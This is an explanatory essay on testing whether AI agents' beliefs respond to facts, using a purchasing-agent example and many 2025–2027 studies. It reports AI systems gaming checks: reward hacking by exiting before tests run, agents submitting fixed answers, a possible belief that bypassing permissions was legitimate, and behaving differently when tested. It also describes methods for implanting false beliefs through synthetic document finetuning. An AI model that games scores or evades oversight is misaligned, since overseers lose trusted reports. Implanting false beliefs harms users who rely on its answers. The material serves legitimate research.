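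In one task, the user had authorised two bags for a flight, while an outdated preference recorded four. Qwen3-4B chose two bags. When the researchers removed the current authorisation, it chose four, and when they also removed the outdated preference, it went back to two. A test with all the evidence in place would have shown no problem. The purchasing agent's live page could hide a reliance on Tuesday's note in the same way, so the protocol is worth repeating with the page offline.

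### Changing only the source

Liao and colleagues also tested whether models respond to the source of a claim. They added one claim to each prompt and changed only whether its label marked the source as trusted or untrusted. Supporting claims agreed with the correct action, while competing claims favored a different one, such as cancelling an order when the customer wanted to exchange the items. Across five open-weight models, the trusted and untrusted versions led to different choices in 5.4% of competing cases and 1.7% of supporting cases.

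A model that ignored the labels completely would show no difference, which would be a fault, so these differences are not error rates. In the competing cases, changing the label from trusted to untrusted corrected a wrong choice 4.0% of the time and made a right one wrong 1.2% of the time, so the models did discount untrusted claims somewhat. But they did not discount them fully, because they chose wrongly 6.7% of the time without the added claim and 9.5% of the time with a competing claim labelled untrusted. The error rate with the untrusted claim rose to 14.9% when the researchers left out the instruction explaining which sources had authority.

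The label changed 0.8% of Qwen3-4B's choices in competing cases, but 15% of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's. All five models are much weaker than today's best, and the researchers deliberately filled the tasks with conflicting material, so the percentages don't show how often deployed agents make these mistakes. Because the label was a line of text, the experiment shows that models respond to being told where a claim came from. It doesn't show that they can work out the source themselves or detect a false label.

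People also disagree about what counts as authorised. When three outside annotators relabelled some of the evidence, their consensus matched the researchers' labels 78.9% of the time. For the purchasing agent, someone has to decide whether an email from the supplier's sales team can override the stock page, and the false-change rate depends on that decision.

### Reading activations instead of running the test

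Hundreds of reruns cost money, so it would be convenient to tell from a model's internal activations what its action depends on. In *Would this change your answer?*, an Anthropic and Anthropic fellows programme project, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible. They built CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real prompts, then looks for the cause by editing the prompt and collecting 30 responses to each version.

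In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names caused most of the mistakes.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They counted an edit as effective if it had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points. In some versions, Claude could also use one of three tools that translate activations into text or lists of concepts. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models under study,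 and replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result.

The tools' output usually included both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool describes activations in ordinary language, and its output explicitly identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the effective edits. A purchasing agent's activations might likewise represent both the live page and Tuesday's note without showing which one the order depends on.

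In their summary of the work for Anthropic, Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers most want such tools when no clean edit is possible, for example to find out whether a model thought it was legitimate to bypass its permissions. Those behaviours are more complex than a coding mistake and may be easier to read from activations. The researchers still advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. Anyone can edit a stock page, so running the test is clearly better in that case.

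### Editing the agent's reasoning

A tester can also edit what the agent writes to itself. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step of an agent's reasoning and let the agent continue. The agent, which used GPT-4o, gave essentially the same final answer in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of scientific cases and 20% of mathematical cases. In one run, the agent reached the same conclusion as before even though its first step had been changed to say that humans do not cause global warming.

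Khanzadeh concludes that the written reasoning in such cases is "Reasoning Theater" and that the answer comes from what the model learned in training. But Khanzadeh observes that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and went back to its original answer. An agent that tracks the truth should do this, because a false sentence planted in its reasoning is not evidence about the climate. The experiment shows that the answers didn't depend on the first step, but they may have depended on later ones. The paper mentions both 500 queries and 30 audited traces, so it is unclear how many cases the percentages represent.

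Suppose a tester changes "the page shows 40 units" to "the page shows 0 units" in the purchasing agent's reasoning, but leaves the page unchanged. If the agent rereads the page and orders the seal, it has corrected the error. To find out whether the order depends on the written step, the tester could make the agent act immediately after that step, before it can reread the page.

### Changing the fact instead of a document

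Editing the stock page and emptying the shelf have different effects. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives the standard definition of an intervention, using a model with an equation for each variable. To intervene on a variable, one deletes its equation and substitutes a fixed value wherever else the variable appears. This can change whatever the variable affects, but not what normally determines it. The page normally gets its figure from the shelf through the supplier's database. When a tester types "0 units" on the page, the edit breaks that connection, so the shelf, the database and every other record stay as they were.

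If a customer had really bought the last box this morning, other records would have changed too, such as the database entry and the estimated delivery date. If a tester edits only the stock count on the page, the agent may see "0 units" beside a promise of delivery tomorrow. It might reasonably suspect an error on the page and order anyway. The test would then record that the agent missed the change, although it might have responded correctly to a real sale. Editing only the count can also make the agent look better than it is, because after a real sale the page may take hours to update.

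A coordinated edit changes every record that would have been different if the belief were false and leaves the rest alone. Which records those are depends on how the seal ran out, so the tester has to specify this. If the last box was sold this morning, Tuesday's note should still show 40 units, but if the supplier discontinued the seal a month ago, the note should change too. The belief is false in both cases, but an agent may detect one and not the other. It makes sense to test the most probable cases first.

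Language models can write coordinated edits, but they often change too much. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues asked models to rewrite 2,377 short scenarios as each would have gone if one thing had been different. GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 produced valid rewrites only 53.94% of the time on average. A common mistake was to change events that the edit could not have affected. In one scenario, a surgeon saw a fractured femur and scheduled surgery. Asked what would have happened if the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy instead, Claude removed the fracture. If a model rewrote the purchasing agent's records like this, it might invent a strike to explain the missing seals, and the tester wouldn't know whether the agent was responding to the strike or the stock count.

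Simulation avoids this problem by generating the records from an underlying state. The tester changes the stock in a simulated warehouse, the software updates the pages and emails that depend on it, and the agent has to find them. *CG-World* (2026) sets out a protocol for simulated worlds and distinguishes changes to what an observer sees from changes to the actions or mechanisms that produce new states. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a mock online shop for testing purchasing agents, where researchers control the listings and can randomise product details.

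*EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used altered copies of databases to catch agents that gave fixed answers. The agent's task was to write a query that reproduced a given result. To make each copy, the researchers deleted 30% of the rows in each large table, along with any rows elsewhere that referred to them, so that the copy remained consistent. A real query returns the appropriate new result on each copy, whereas a query that just prints the original answer returns the same result every time. When the researchers trained an agent without checking its queries against the copies, it stopped consulting the database and submitted only fixed answers.

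| Method | What the tester changes | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single edit | One document in the agent's input | Whether the action depends on that document | Other records that would have been different |
| Coordinated edit | Every record in the input that would have been different | Whether the action follows a consistent set of evidence | Whether the agent would have found those records |
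| Simulated change | The state that produces the records | Whether the whole agent finds the change and acts on it | Faults in real records that the simulation leaves out |

Testing the whole agent gives much lower scores than testing only its judgment. Lin and colleagues tested three combinations of model and software both ways on the same cases. The models were right at least 95% of the time when they only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, but succeeded at most 52% of the time when they had to gather the evidence and act on it.

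The cause of a failure is harder to find in a full run. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that clean comparisons are rarely possible in realistic settings, because each run follows its own sequence of pages and decisions. After the simulated seal sells out, the agent might open a different page, read an unrelated offer and order from another supplier. So although a simulated change is better for finding out whether an agent responds to the fact, single edits are better for finding out why it doesn't.

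### The same facts through different software

Even when the facts stay the same, an agent's beliefs can depend on its harness, the software that passes information and actions between the model and its environment. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2027) compared six harnesses while keeping the task, model and environment fixed. One passed on everything unfiltered, another blocked risky commands, and another skipped expensive checks to save money. Yi and Song asked the model what it believed about its progress, the cause of any failure and the best next step, and how it expected these to develop.

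On eight coding tasks, the average distance between beliefs under the unfiltered harness and those under each of the others was about 0.39 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are hard to interpret because one component, the difference between recommended actions, was at or near its maximum throughout. For a more informative comparison, the researchers sorted the recommended actions into six broad categories and compared matched pairs of harnesses. The actions fell into different categories in 28% of the quarter of pairs whose beliefs about progress, failures and numerical forecasts differed least, and in 59.5% of the quarter whose beliefs differed most.

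The beliefs in this study were forecasts, and Yi and Song did not check them against what happened. Some of the differences may have been appropriate, since a model should believe that a command didn't run if its harness blocked it. The results show that software can change what a model believes about a task, but they don't show which harness leads to more accurate beliefs.

Lin and colleagues found differences in completed runs as well. They ran Qwen3.8-Flash three times on each of 570 tasks under each of two harnesses. The success rates were close, at 62.1% and 59.3%, but the majority result of the three runs differed between the harnesses on 134 tasks. If a developer changes the purchasing agent's harness, earlier test results may no longer apply, even if the model is the same and the average score barely changes.

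### From the page to the shelf

Editing an agent's input tests only the last part of the path from fact to action. In the worked example, the missed-change rate is 12% no matter how often the real page is wrong, because the tester typed in the zero without checking a shelf. If the page is correct for 90% of empty shelves and the agent has no other information, it places an order for about 20% of empty shelves. If the page is correct for only half of them, it places an order for about 54%.

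Someone can estimate how often the page is correct by visiting the warehouse at random times and comparing the shelf with the page. A simulation can include delayed updates and failed searches, but setting realistic rates for them requires the same measurements. Neither method helps when the agent ignores the page and answers from its weights, because then no document in its input contains the belief.

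## How can one test beliefs that are stored only in a model's weights?

Suppose the purchasing agent orders a seal for a hot-water pump without looking up its temperature limit, because the model learned in training that this type of seal withstands 120 °C. A tester who wants to know what that belief depends on has no text to edit, because the belief is stored somewhere among billions of weights. The weights also include no list of the catalogues, manuals and forum posts that the model learned from.

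The belief that the seal withstands 120 °C could be false in two ways. The manufacturer might have switched to a cheaper rubber last month, after the model was trained. The agent would still hold the belief, because its weights would not have changed. Any belief held only in fixed weights is insensitive to changes after training, and no experiment is needed to show this. Alternatively, the seal might never have withstood 120 °C. The catalogues and manuals would then have given a lower figure, and a model trained on them would probably have learned it. This second counterfactual concerns a model with a different training history.

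To test directly whether a model's belief would have been different if the facts had been different, someone would have to train a second model from scratch on the text that would have been written in that case. This is far too expensive to do for each belief, and nobody knows exactly what that text would be. Researchers can instead train an existing model further on changed text, infer its beliefs from its choices, or read them from its internal activations.

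### Changing the training text

Synthetic document finetuning means training an existing model further on generated documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant 24 false facts of four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
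| Conceivable event before then | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. They then used a language model to list types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and to write and revise 40,000 such documents. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents, partly so that the finetuned model wouldn't bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. In most experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on one false claim at a time. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim.

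This is a coordinated edit of the training text. The description determines what else would be different, for example whether the Earth's year would still be the same length under an inverse cube law of gravity. But the model has already trained on text about the real world, so for most of these facts the new belief has to displace an old one. Events after the training data ended avoid this problem, but they are a weak test because the researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime. The model often rated the false version as more plausible even before training on the edited text.

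Slocum and colleagues compared finetuning with prompting and weight editing, which both take less compute. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to link a subject to a new object, such as "the capital of France" to "Rome".

### How deep an implanted belief goes

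A model might repeat an implanted claim without believing it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured "belief depth", or how much an implanted belief behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept the claim under pressure, and whether its internal representation of the claim resembled those of true statements.

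One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450 °F, not 350 °F. To see whether this belief affected related tasks, the researchers asked the models for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted and finetuned models applied false claims in tasks like these, although less so when the claims were egregious. Edited models mostly didn't apply them.

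Weight editing did badly partly because it works on short sentences with one subject and one object. The researchers had to break each description into such sentences, and one like "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Editing often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest. If an engineer used weight editing to correct the purchasing agent's belief about the seal, the agent might give the new limit when asked but still choose the seal for a pump that runs hotter than that limit.

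The researchers told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had another model argue against the false claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while finetuned ones usually kept it, except for some of the egregious falsehoods. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training a model to believe facts stated in its prompt produces beliefs that resist such push-back less well. A finetuned Qwen3-32B was about as likely to hold the false belief when it reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens as when it answered immediately.

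To test whether the finetuned models were only pretending to believe the claims, the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but much worse when also told to scrutinise its reasoning, so pretence alone doesn't explain the finetuned models' behaviour. Some beliefs still depended on the setting. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

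For the internal test, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. After prompting or finetuning, these probes classed most of the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false. A stricter test looked for any feature that would reveal the implanted falsehoods. It used a smaller model with 20 false facts and 20 true ones implanted, plus 20 facts that the researchers had left alone. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the finetuned events from after the training data ended and three of the five conceivable earlier ones.

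A probe that can pick out an implanted claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected traces of that.

### Consistent documents matter more than credible ones

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to find out what made finetuning work. They began with documents that were vague, sometimes contradicted the description and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". The belief became much stronger when they made the documents consistent with the description and more direct in stating the claim. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

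The apparent credibility of the sources made little difference. The models came to believe the claim about equally whether the people and institutions in the documents were all real and well known, were all invented, or had their affiliations removed. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

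Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about a claim roughly as well as models trained on many kinds of document, but they used the claim less in related tasks. Models typically came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more.

Models do respond to credibility when they can compare sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models given conflicting claims in a prompt clearly preferred those from more credible sources. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, all the new documents supported the same claim, so the models never had to choose between a credible new source and a less credible one. Their result may not hold for documents that make conflicting claims.

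These findings show that beliefs in the weights can be highly evidence sensitive, where the evidence is the training text. They don't show fact sensitivity, because cakes still bake best at 350 °F. The model is in the position of the newspaper readers in Harman's story, who believed the false denials. Its belief about the seal's temperature limit can track the fact only as well as the documents do. As with websites that take their stock figures from one database, thousands of web pages that copied a misprint from one catalogue could produce a firm but false belief. (How many copies this would take in ordinary training is another matter, since the false documents made up half of Slocum and colleagues' training mix.)

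### Implanted beliefs and later training

An implanted belief can pass tests of depth and still lack the effects a real one would have. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score its work, for example by making a program exit before any tests run. Models that learn to do this in training can also become misaligned in other ways. Telling a model in its training prompts that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider misalignment, so the researchers asked whether implanting the belief that it is acceptable would do the same.

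Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then endorsed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged. But when it learned to reward hack on coding problems, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined score for misaligned behaviour, such as framing a human colleague, the models from its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. With the prompt, models that learned to reward hack scored about the same as models that never did.

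Models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances adopted those stances when they later learned to reward hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the one between reward hacking and misalignment. The belief they implanted was about what is acceptable, so the result may not apply to a factual belief, such as one about a seal's temperature limit. Still, if a developer corrects an agent's belief this way and then trains the agent further, the correction may not shape what it learns next.

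Using finetuned models to study belief also involves some circularity. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model has acquired the intended belief takes much the same methods as finding out what any other model believes. Slocum and colleagues relied mostly on what models wrote, but an agent's choices can provide a different kind of evidence.

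### Inferring beliefs from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, if an agent is capable enough, one can reconstruct how its environment works from the agent's choices alone, without access to its weights or activations.

In this setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent receives a goal of one or more steps in order, and the number of steps is the goal's depth. An agent has failure rate d for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving every such goal is at least 1 − d times the best possible chance for that goal.

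The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a tester wants to know how often the purchasing agent expects a certain courier to deliver the next day. The agent will send 25 parcels, and it must first press one of two buttons:

- Button A commits it to the goal that at most k parcels arrive the next day.
- Button B commits it to the goal that more than k do.

When k is 0, B is almost certain to succeed, and when k is 25, A is. The tester raises k until the agent switches from B to A. If the courier really delivers 80% of parcels the next day, B has a 62% chance of success at k = 19 and a 42% chance at k = 20. A perfect agent therefore switches at 20, and 20/25 equals the courier's true rate of 80%. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must also switch at 20, because pressing the wrong button at k = 19 or k = 20 would reduce its chance of success to less than 90% of the best possible chance.

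Each attempt takes two steps, since the agent must get back to the starting state before trying again, and pressing the button takes one more. So 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51, and 100 attempts a goal of depth 201. The theorem guarantees that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of d = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n = 51 and about 0.053 when n = 201. The error can be small even for a poor agent if its goals are long enough. With d = 0.9, it is at most about 0.105 when n = 451.

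Beliefs about rare events are harder to recover. If the courier loses one parcel in 200, the chance that it loses none of 100 parcels is about 61%. A perfect agent would therefore bet on no losses, just as it would if it believed losses were impossible. This matters because sensitivity is hardest to check in beliefs that are almost always true.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 20, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.160 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.044 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The agents planned with explicit internal models, so the researchers knew there was a model to recover.

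### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem implies that if two agents are equally competent, each in a world where the courier's record is very different, they must make different choices. Competence at long goals therefore requires choices that vary with the facts. But the theorem doesn't show that a particular agent would have been competent if the world had been different. If the courier's service got worse last week and the agent still relies on the old record, it no longer meets the assumption of competence, so the theorem no longer applies to it.

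A variant in the same paper is more useful for testing such an agent because it assumes only that the agent's choices are close to the best ones by its own model of the world. The tester can then use the same queries to recover that model, accurate or not, and compare it with the courier's records. Some language models don't meet even this weaker assumption. Many of the bets that Pal and colleagues collected went against the model's own stated confidence, though Smolin and Wilder found much more consistent choices in the strongest models.

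The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the environment's full state, that the probabilities stay the same, and that every state can be reached from every other. A warehouse doesn't meet the first two conditions, since the agent can't see the shelf and supply patterns change. If a supplier closes for good, the third condition fails too, because the states in which it was open can't be reached again.

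Richens and colleagues proved that, in general, the choices of an agent that pursues only one-step goals can't be used to narrow down the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose every available courier has the same probability of delivering the next day. A perfect agent with a single parcel to send can choose any of them, whether that probability is 10% or 90%, so its choice doesn't reveal the probability. Richens and colleagues also note that their main theorem shows only that an agent's policy contains a model of the world, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

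*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of these conditions. The original proof covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes extended it to agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could flip a coin on every either-or goal and reveal nothing. The world must still be finite and unchanging, with every state reachable from every other.

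Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough when the agent doesn't randomise. For the courier, the agent would choose between a run of on-time deliveries and a run of late ones. If the true rate is 80%, a perfect agent prefers seven on-time deliveries in a row (21% likely) to one late delivery (20%), but prefers one late delivery to eight on-time ones in a row (17%). From these two choices, we can infer that the rate is between about 80% and 81%.

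Cifuentes's remaining, odder result is that the theorem holds even if the agent can't see the state of the world, or sees the same thing in every state. This is because the goals concern the real states and have no time limit. After its first choice, the agent can achieve them by acting at random, without ever knowing that it has succeeded, so it needs to know the odds only to make that first choice. If the goals concerned what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world. Likewise, a purchasing agent whose goal is to find a page that shows the seal in stock has to predict what the page will show, not whether the seal is actually in stock.

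### Reading beliefs from activations

Researchers can also look for a belief inside the model. As a model processes a statement, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the statement as true if the total is high enough. Researchers set these weights using statements they already know to be true or false. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a statement's activations lie along it. A tester could train a probe on engineering facts and then apply it to "this type of seal withstands 120 °C".

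Such probes can work well across subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind generally worked on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5, at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model had abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. If the factory owner insists that the seal withstands 120 °C and the agent agrees, a probe of this kind may not reveal whether the model represents the claim as false. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did detect such lies, so the model's activations contained the information needed to detect them.

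Probes can also show how firmly a belief fits with a model's other beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The paper considers the other claims the model doesn't reject, and defines a belief's stability as the share of them that, when assumed true, leave the model's confidence in the belief above a threshold. It estimates this by applying probes to statements of the form "Given x, P", where P is the belief and x is another claim. In 30 of 36 combinations of 12 models and three subject areas, less stable beliefs moved more under repeated challenge than equally probable but more stable ones. Measuring stability could therefore help a developer find the beliefs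 in the weights that an insistent user is most likely to change.

A persistent objection is that a probe may detect a pattern in its labelled training data rather than the model's beliefs. If the true statements in that data are also the more familiar ones, the probe may learn to detect familiarity and then classify a popular misconception as true. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that some early truth probes failed on simple negations, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that even probes that work on new datasets may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

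One of Ying and colleagues' tests shows how much a probe depends on the labels used to train it. They told a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user expected false statements, and labelled true statements as lies. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it ranked them the wrong way round more often than not.

### Testing a probe by changing the activations

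Herrmann and Levinstein count a representation as a belief only if the model uses it, which a probe's classification accuracy can't establish. Researchers can test for use by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's output changes as the new belief would imply.

The most accurate probe can fail this test completely. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from Llama 2 7B. For a person born in the 1920s, for example, they then replaced the activation along the probe's direction with the value for someone born in the 1980s. If the model used that direction, its predicted decade should have moved towards the 1980s. With the probe that best fitted the data, the prediction remained about 3.7 decades from the target decade, the same as with no intervention. A probe that fitted the data less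 closely reduced the error to about 2.7 decades, and a direction chosen for its effect on the output reduced it to about 2.5.

The explanation lies in how the standard fitting method sets the weights. For each independent direction in the data,

weight = covariance with the label / (variance along the direction + c)

where c is zero in the plain method. Suppose the model uses a direction with covariance 0.5 and variance 1, and doesn't use another with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001. The plain method gives the useful direction a weight of 0.5 and the useless one a weight of 10. With c at 0.1, the weights are about 0.45 and 0.01. This correction, called regularisation, keeps directions along which the activations barely vary from dominating the probe.

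Overfitting could explain the good fit on birth years, because Emneby and colleagues measured it on the data they had used to train the probe. It can't explain the results of their other experiment, because they trained those probes on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. In that experiment, a small model had to predict symbols from a source with three hidden states, and the correct belief could be calculated exactly. The unregularised probe read the belief almost perfectly, but changing the activations along its directions produced an error about 100 times larger than with the regularised probe. They recommend choosing the amount of regularisation by how well interventions work, not by how well the probe predicts.

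Other interventions have also had mixed results. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which the model Minerva-7B suppressed a true answer. Removing the direction that a probe used to separate the cases restored the true answer on none of them, while removing the direction for the false answer's first token restored it on 11. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along directions specific to one subject made a model more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general truth direction made it slightly worse. The direction that best detects truth may therefore not be one the model relies on.

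Some representations of beliefs do affect what a model does. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), researchers inserted a belief into the activations of a model that makes recommendations. In the middle layers, the new belief predicted whether the recommendation would change with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Changing the activations at random had almost no effect. In the upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but inserting a different one no longer affected the recommendation.

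For the purchasing agent, a tester could take the activation for a seal that the model believes fails at 90 °C and swap it into the run where the agent is about to order. If the agent then rejects the seal, its order depends on that representation. The swap doesn't show where the belief came from, so the tester would also have to train a copy of the model on documents that give a lower limit and see whether the copy still places the order. Even then, an agent that recognised the test might behave differently in the factory.

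## Can records of where each belief came from keep beliefs up to date?

A model's weights contain no record of which documents a belief came from, but software can keep one for the beliefs an agent forms while it works. Suppose the purchasing agent concludes that the factory can get ten pump seals because the supplier's page shows 40 units, and the software records that reason. If the figure turns out to be wrong, the software can find the conclusion and withdraw it, using an idea that is almost fifty years old.

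### Truth maintenance systems

Doyle's *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (1978) and *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describe the truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for another program's beliefs. The other program, the problem solver, draws inferences, and for each one the truth maintenance system stores a justification linking the conclusion to its premises. A belief is "in" if all the premises of at least one of its justifications are in, and "out" otherwise.

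A belief that is out lacks a valid justification, but it may still be true. If the agent discovers that the page's figure was a typing error, it loses its reason to believe that 40 units are in stock, but it hasn't learned that the shelf is empty. Justifications also can't be circular. If the agent infers that Friday's repair can go ahead because it can get a seal, it can't then use the planned repair as a reason to believe that it can get a seal.

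A small network shows how this works. The purchasing agent starts with three premises:

- **P:** the supplier's page shows 40 units.
- **C:** a clerk has set one seal aside for the factory.
- **F:** the fitter is free on Friday.

It infers from P that the factory can get ten seals. It also infers from P, and separately from C, that the factory can get one seal. It combines this last belief with F to infer that Friday's repair can go ahead.

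| Conclusion | Sets of premises that support it | After P goes out | After C goes out too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factory can get ten seals | {P} | Out | Out |
| The factory can get one seal | {P} or {C} | In | Out |
| Friday's repair can go ahead | {P, F} or {C, F} | In | Out |

Withdrawing P removes only the conclusion that rested on P alone. The repair stays on the schedule because the clerk's reservation still supports it. In Nozick's terms, withdrawing beliefs that have lost their support helps with sensitivity, and keeping beliefs that still have other support helps with adherence.

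The second column of the table follows a later design, described in *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer 1986). Doyle's system kept one consistent set of current beliefs and relabelled them whenever a premise changed. De Kleer's system labels each belief with every set of assumptions that supports it. To find out what the agent would believe without P, the software checks whether each belief has a supporting set that doesn't contain P. This answers the counterfactual question without changing any beliefs, provided the recorded reasons are the ones the agent relies on. The system can also store incompatible assumptions at the same time, because a contradiction affects only the conclusions that depend on both.

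A justification can also depend on the absence of a belief. For example, the agent may believe that the seal fits the pump unless it has evidence to the contrary. If a recall notice arrives, the agent drops the belief, even though none of its premises has changed.

These systems relied on the problem solver to report every inference. A language model draws conclusions in ordinary sentences and doesn't normally report what each one is based on, so an agent's software has to get that information in some other way.

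### Recording dependencies as they arise

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without links. A simulated agent publishes items such as software libraries, but should publish them only if they pass verification. An item fails if anything it depends on fails. In one history, the agent's memory records that a library passed. The library depends on a model signed with a certain key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. When the user then asks to publish the library, a search of the memory finds the old "passed" record but nothing about the key.

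The agent used GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off and was told to reuse whatever was already established in its memory. With a memory of separate facts, it published 62% of the items that should have failed because of something they depended on. Every record behind these mistakes was true when the agent stored it. Letting the model see the entire memory when both writing and reading reduced the figure only to 25%.

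The researchers' own system, Tether, has the model record what each verdict depends on as it reaches the verdict, when those dependencies are usually in view. Later, ordinary software searches the whole memory and changes a verdict from "passed" to "unsettled" if anything it depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed. With Tether, the agent published 4 of 1,364 such items (0.3%), compared with 844 for the memory of separate facts. It also made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every verdict after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

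Recorded links could help the purchasing agent in the same way. A message that the supplier's courier no longer delivers on Thursdays mentions neither the seal nor the repair, but the software could follow the links to both.

### Deciding what new information replaces

Some dependencies never appear in any record. For example, a user who cycles to work doesn't say that this depends on having two healthy legs. CUPMEM, the prototype memory system that Chao and colleagues built alongside their STALE benchmark, has a language model infer these dependencies when new information arrives.

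CUPMEM files memories under a fixed set of headings, such as health or location. When a new conversation comes in, the model extracts possible changes and searches for old memories they might affect. It looks under the same heading, under related headings (an injury may affect travel), and among a limited number of memories from elsewhere. It then makes one of four decisions about each old memory:

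- **Keep:** it still holds.
- **Stale:** it is now only history.
- **Replace:** a new value takes its place.
- **Unknown:** it is no longer safe to rely on, but the new value isn't clear.

If the purchasing agent read about a flood at the supplier's warehouse, "unknown" would be the right decision about the stock of seals, because the flood may or may not have reached the seals. When the agent later answers a request, CUPMEM treats only active memories as current and prevents the answer from relying on stale or unknown ones.

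With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the gains were uneven:

| Test | Direct conflicts: model alone | Direct conflicts: CUPMEM | Propagated conflicts: model alone | Propagated conflicts: CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the change | 30% | 91% | 9.5% | 89% |
| Resists the false premise | 0% | 78% | 0% | 75% |
| Acts on the update | 11% | 32% | 1.5% | 43% |

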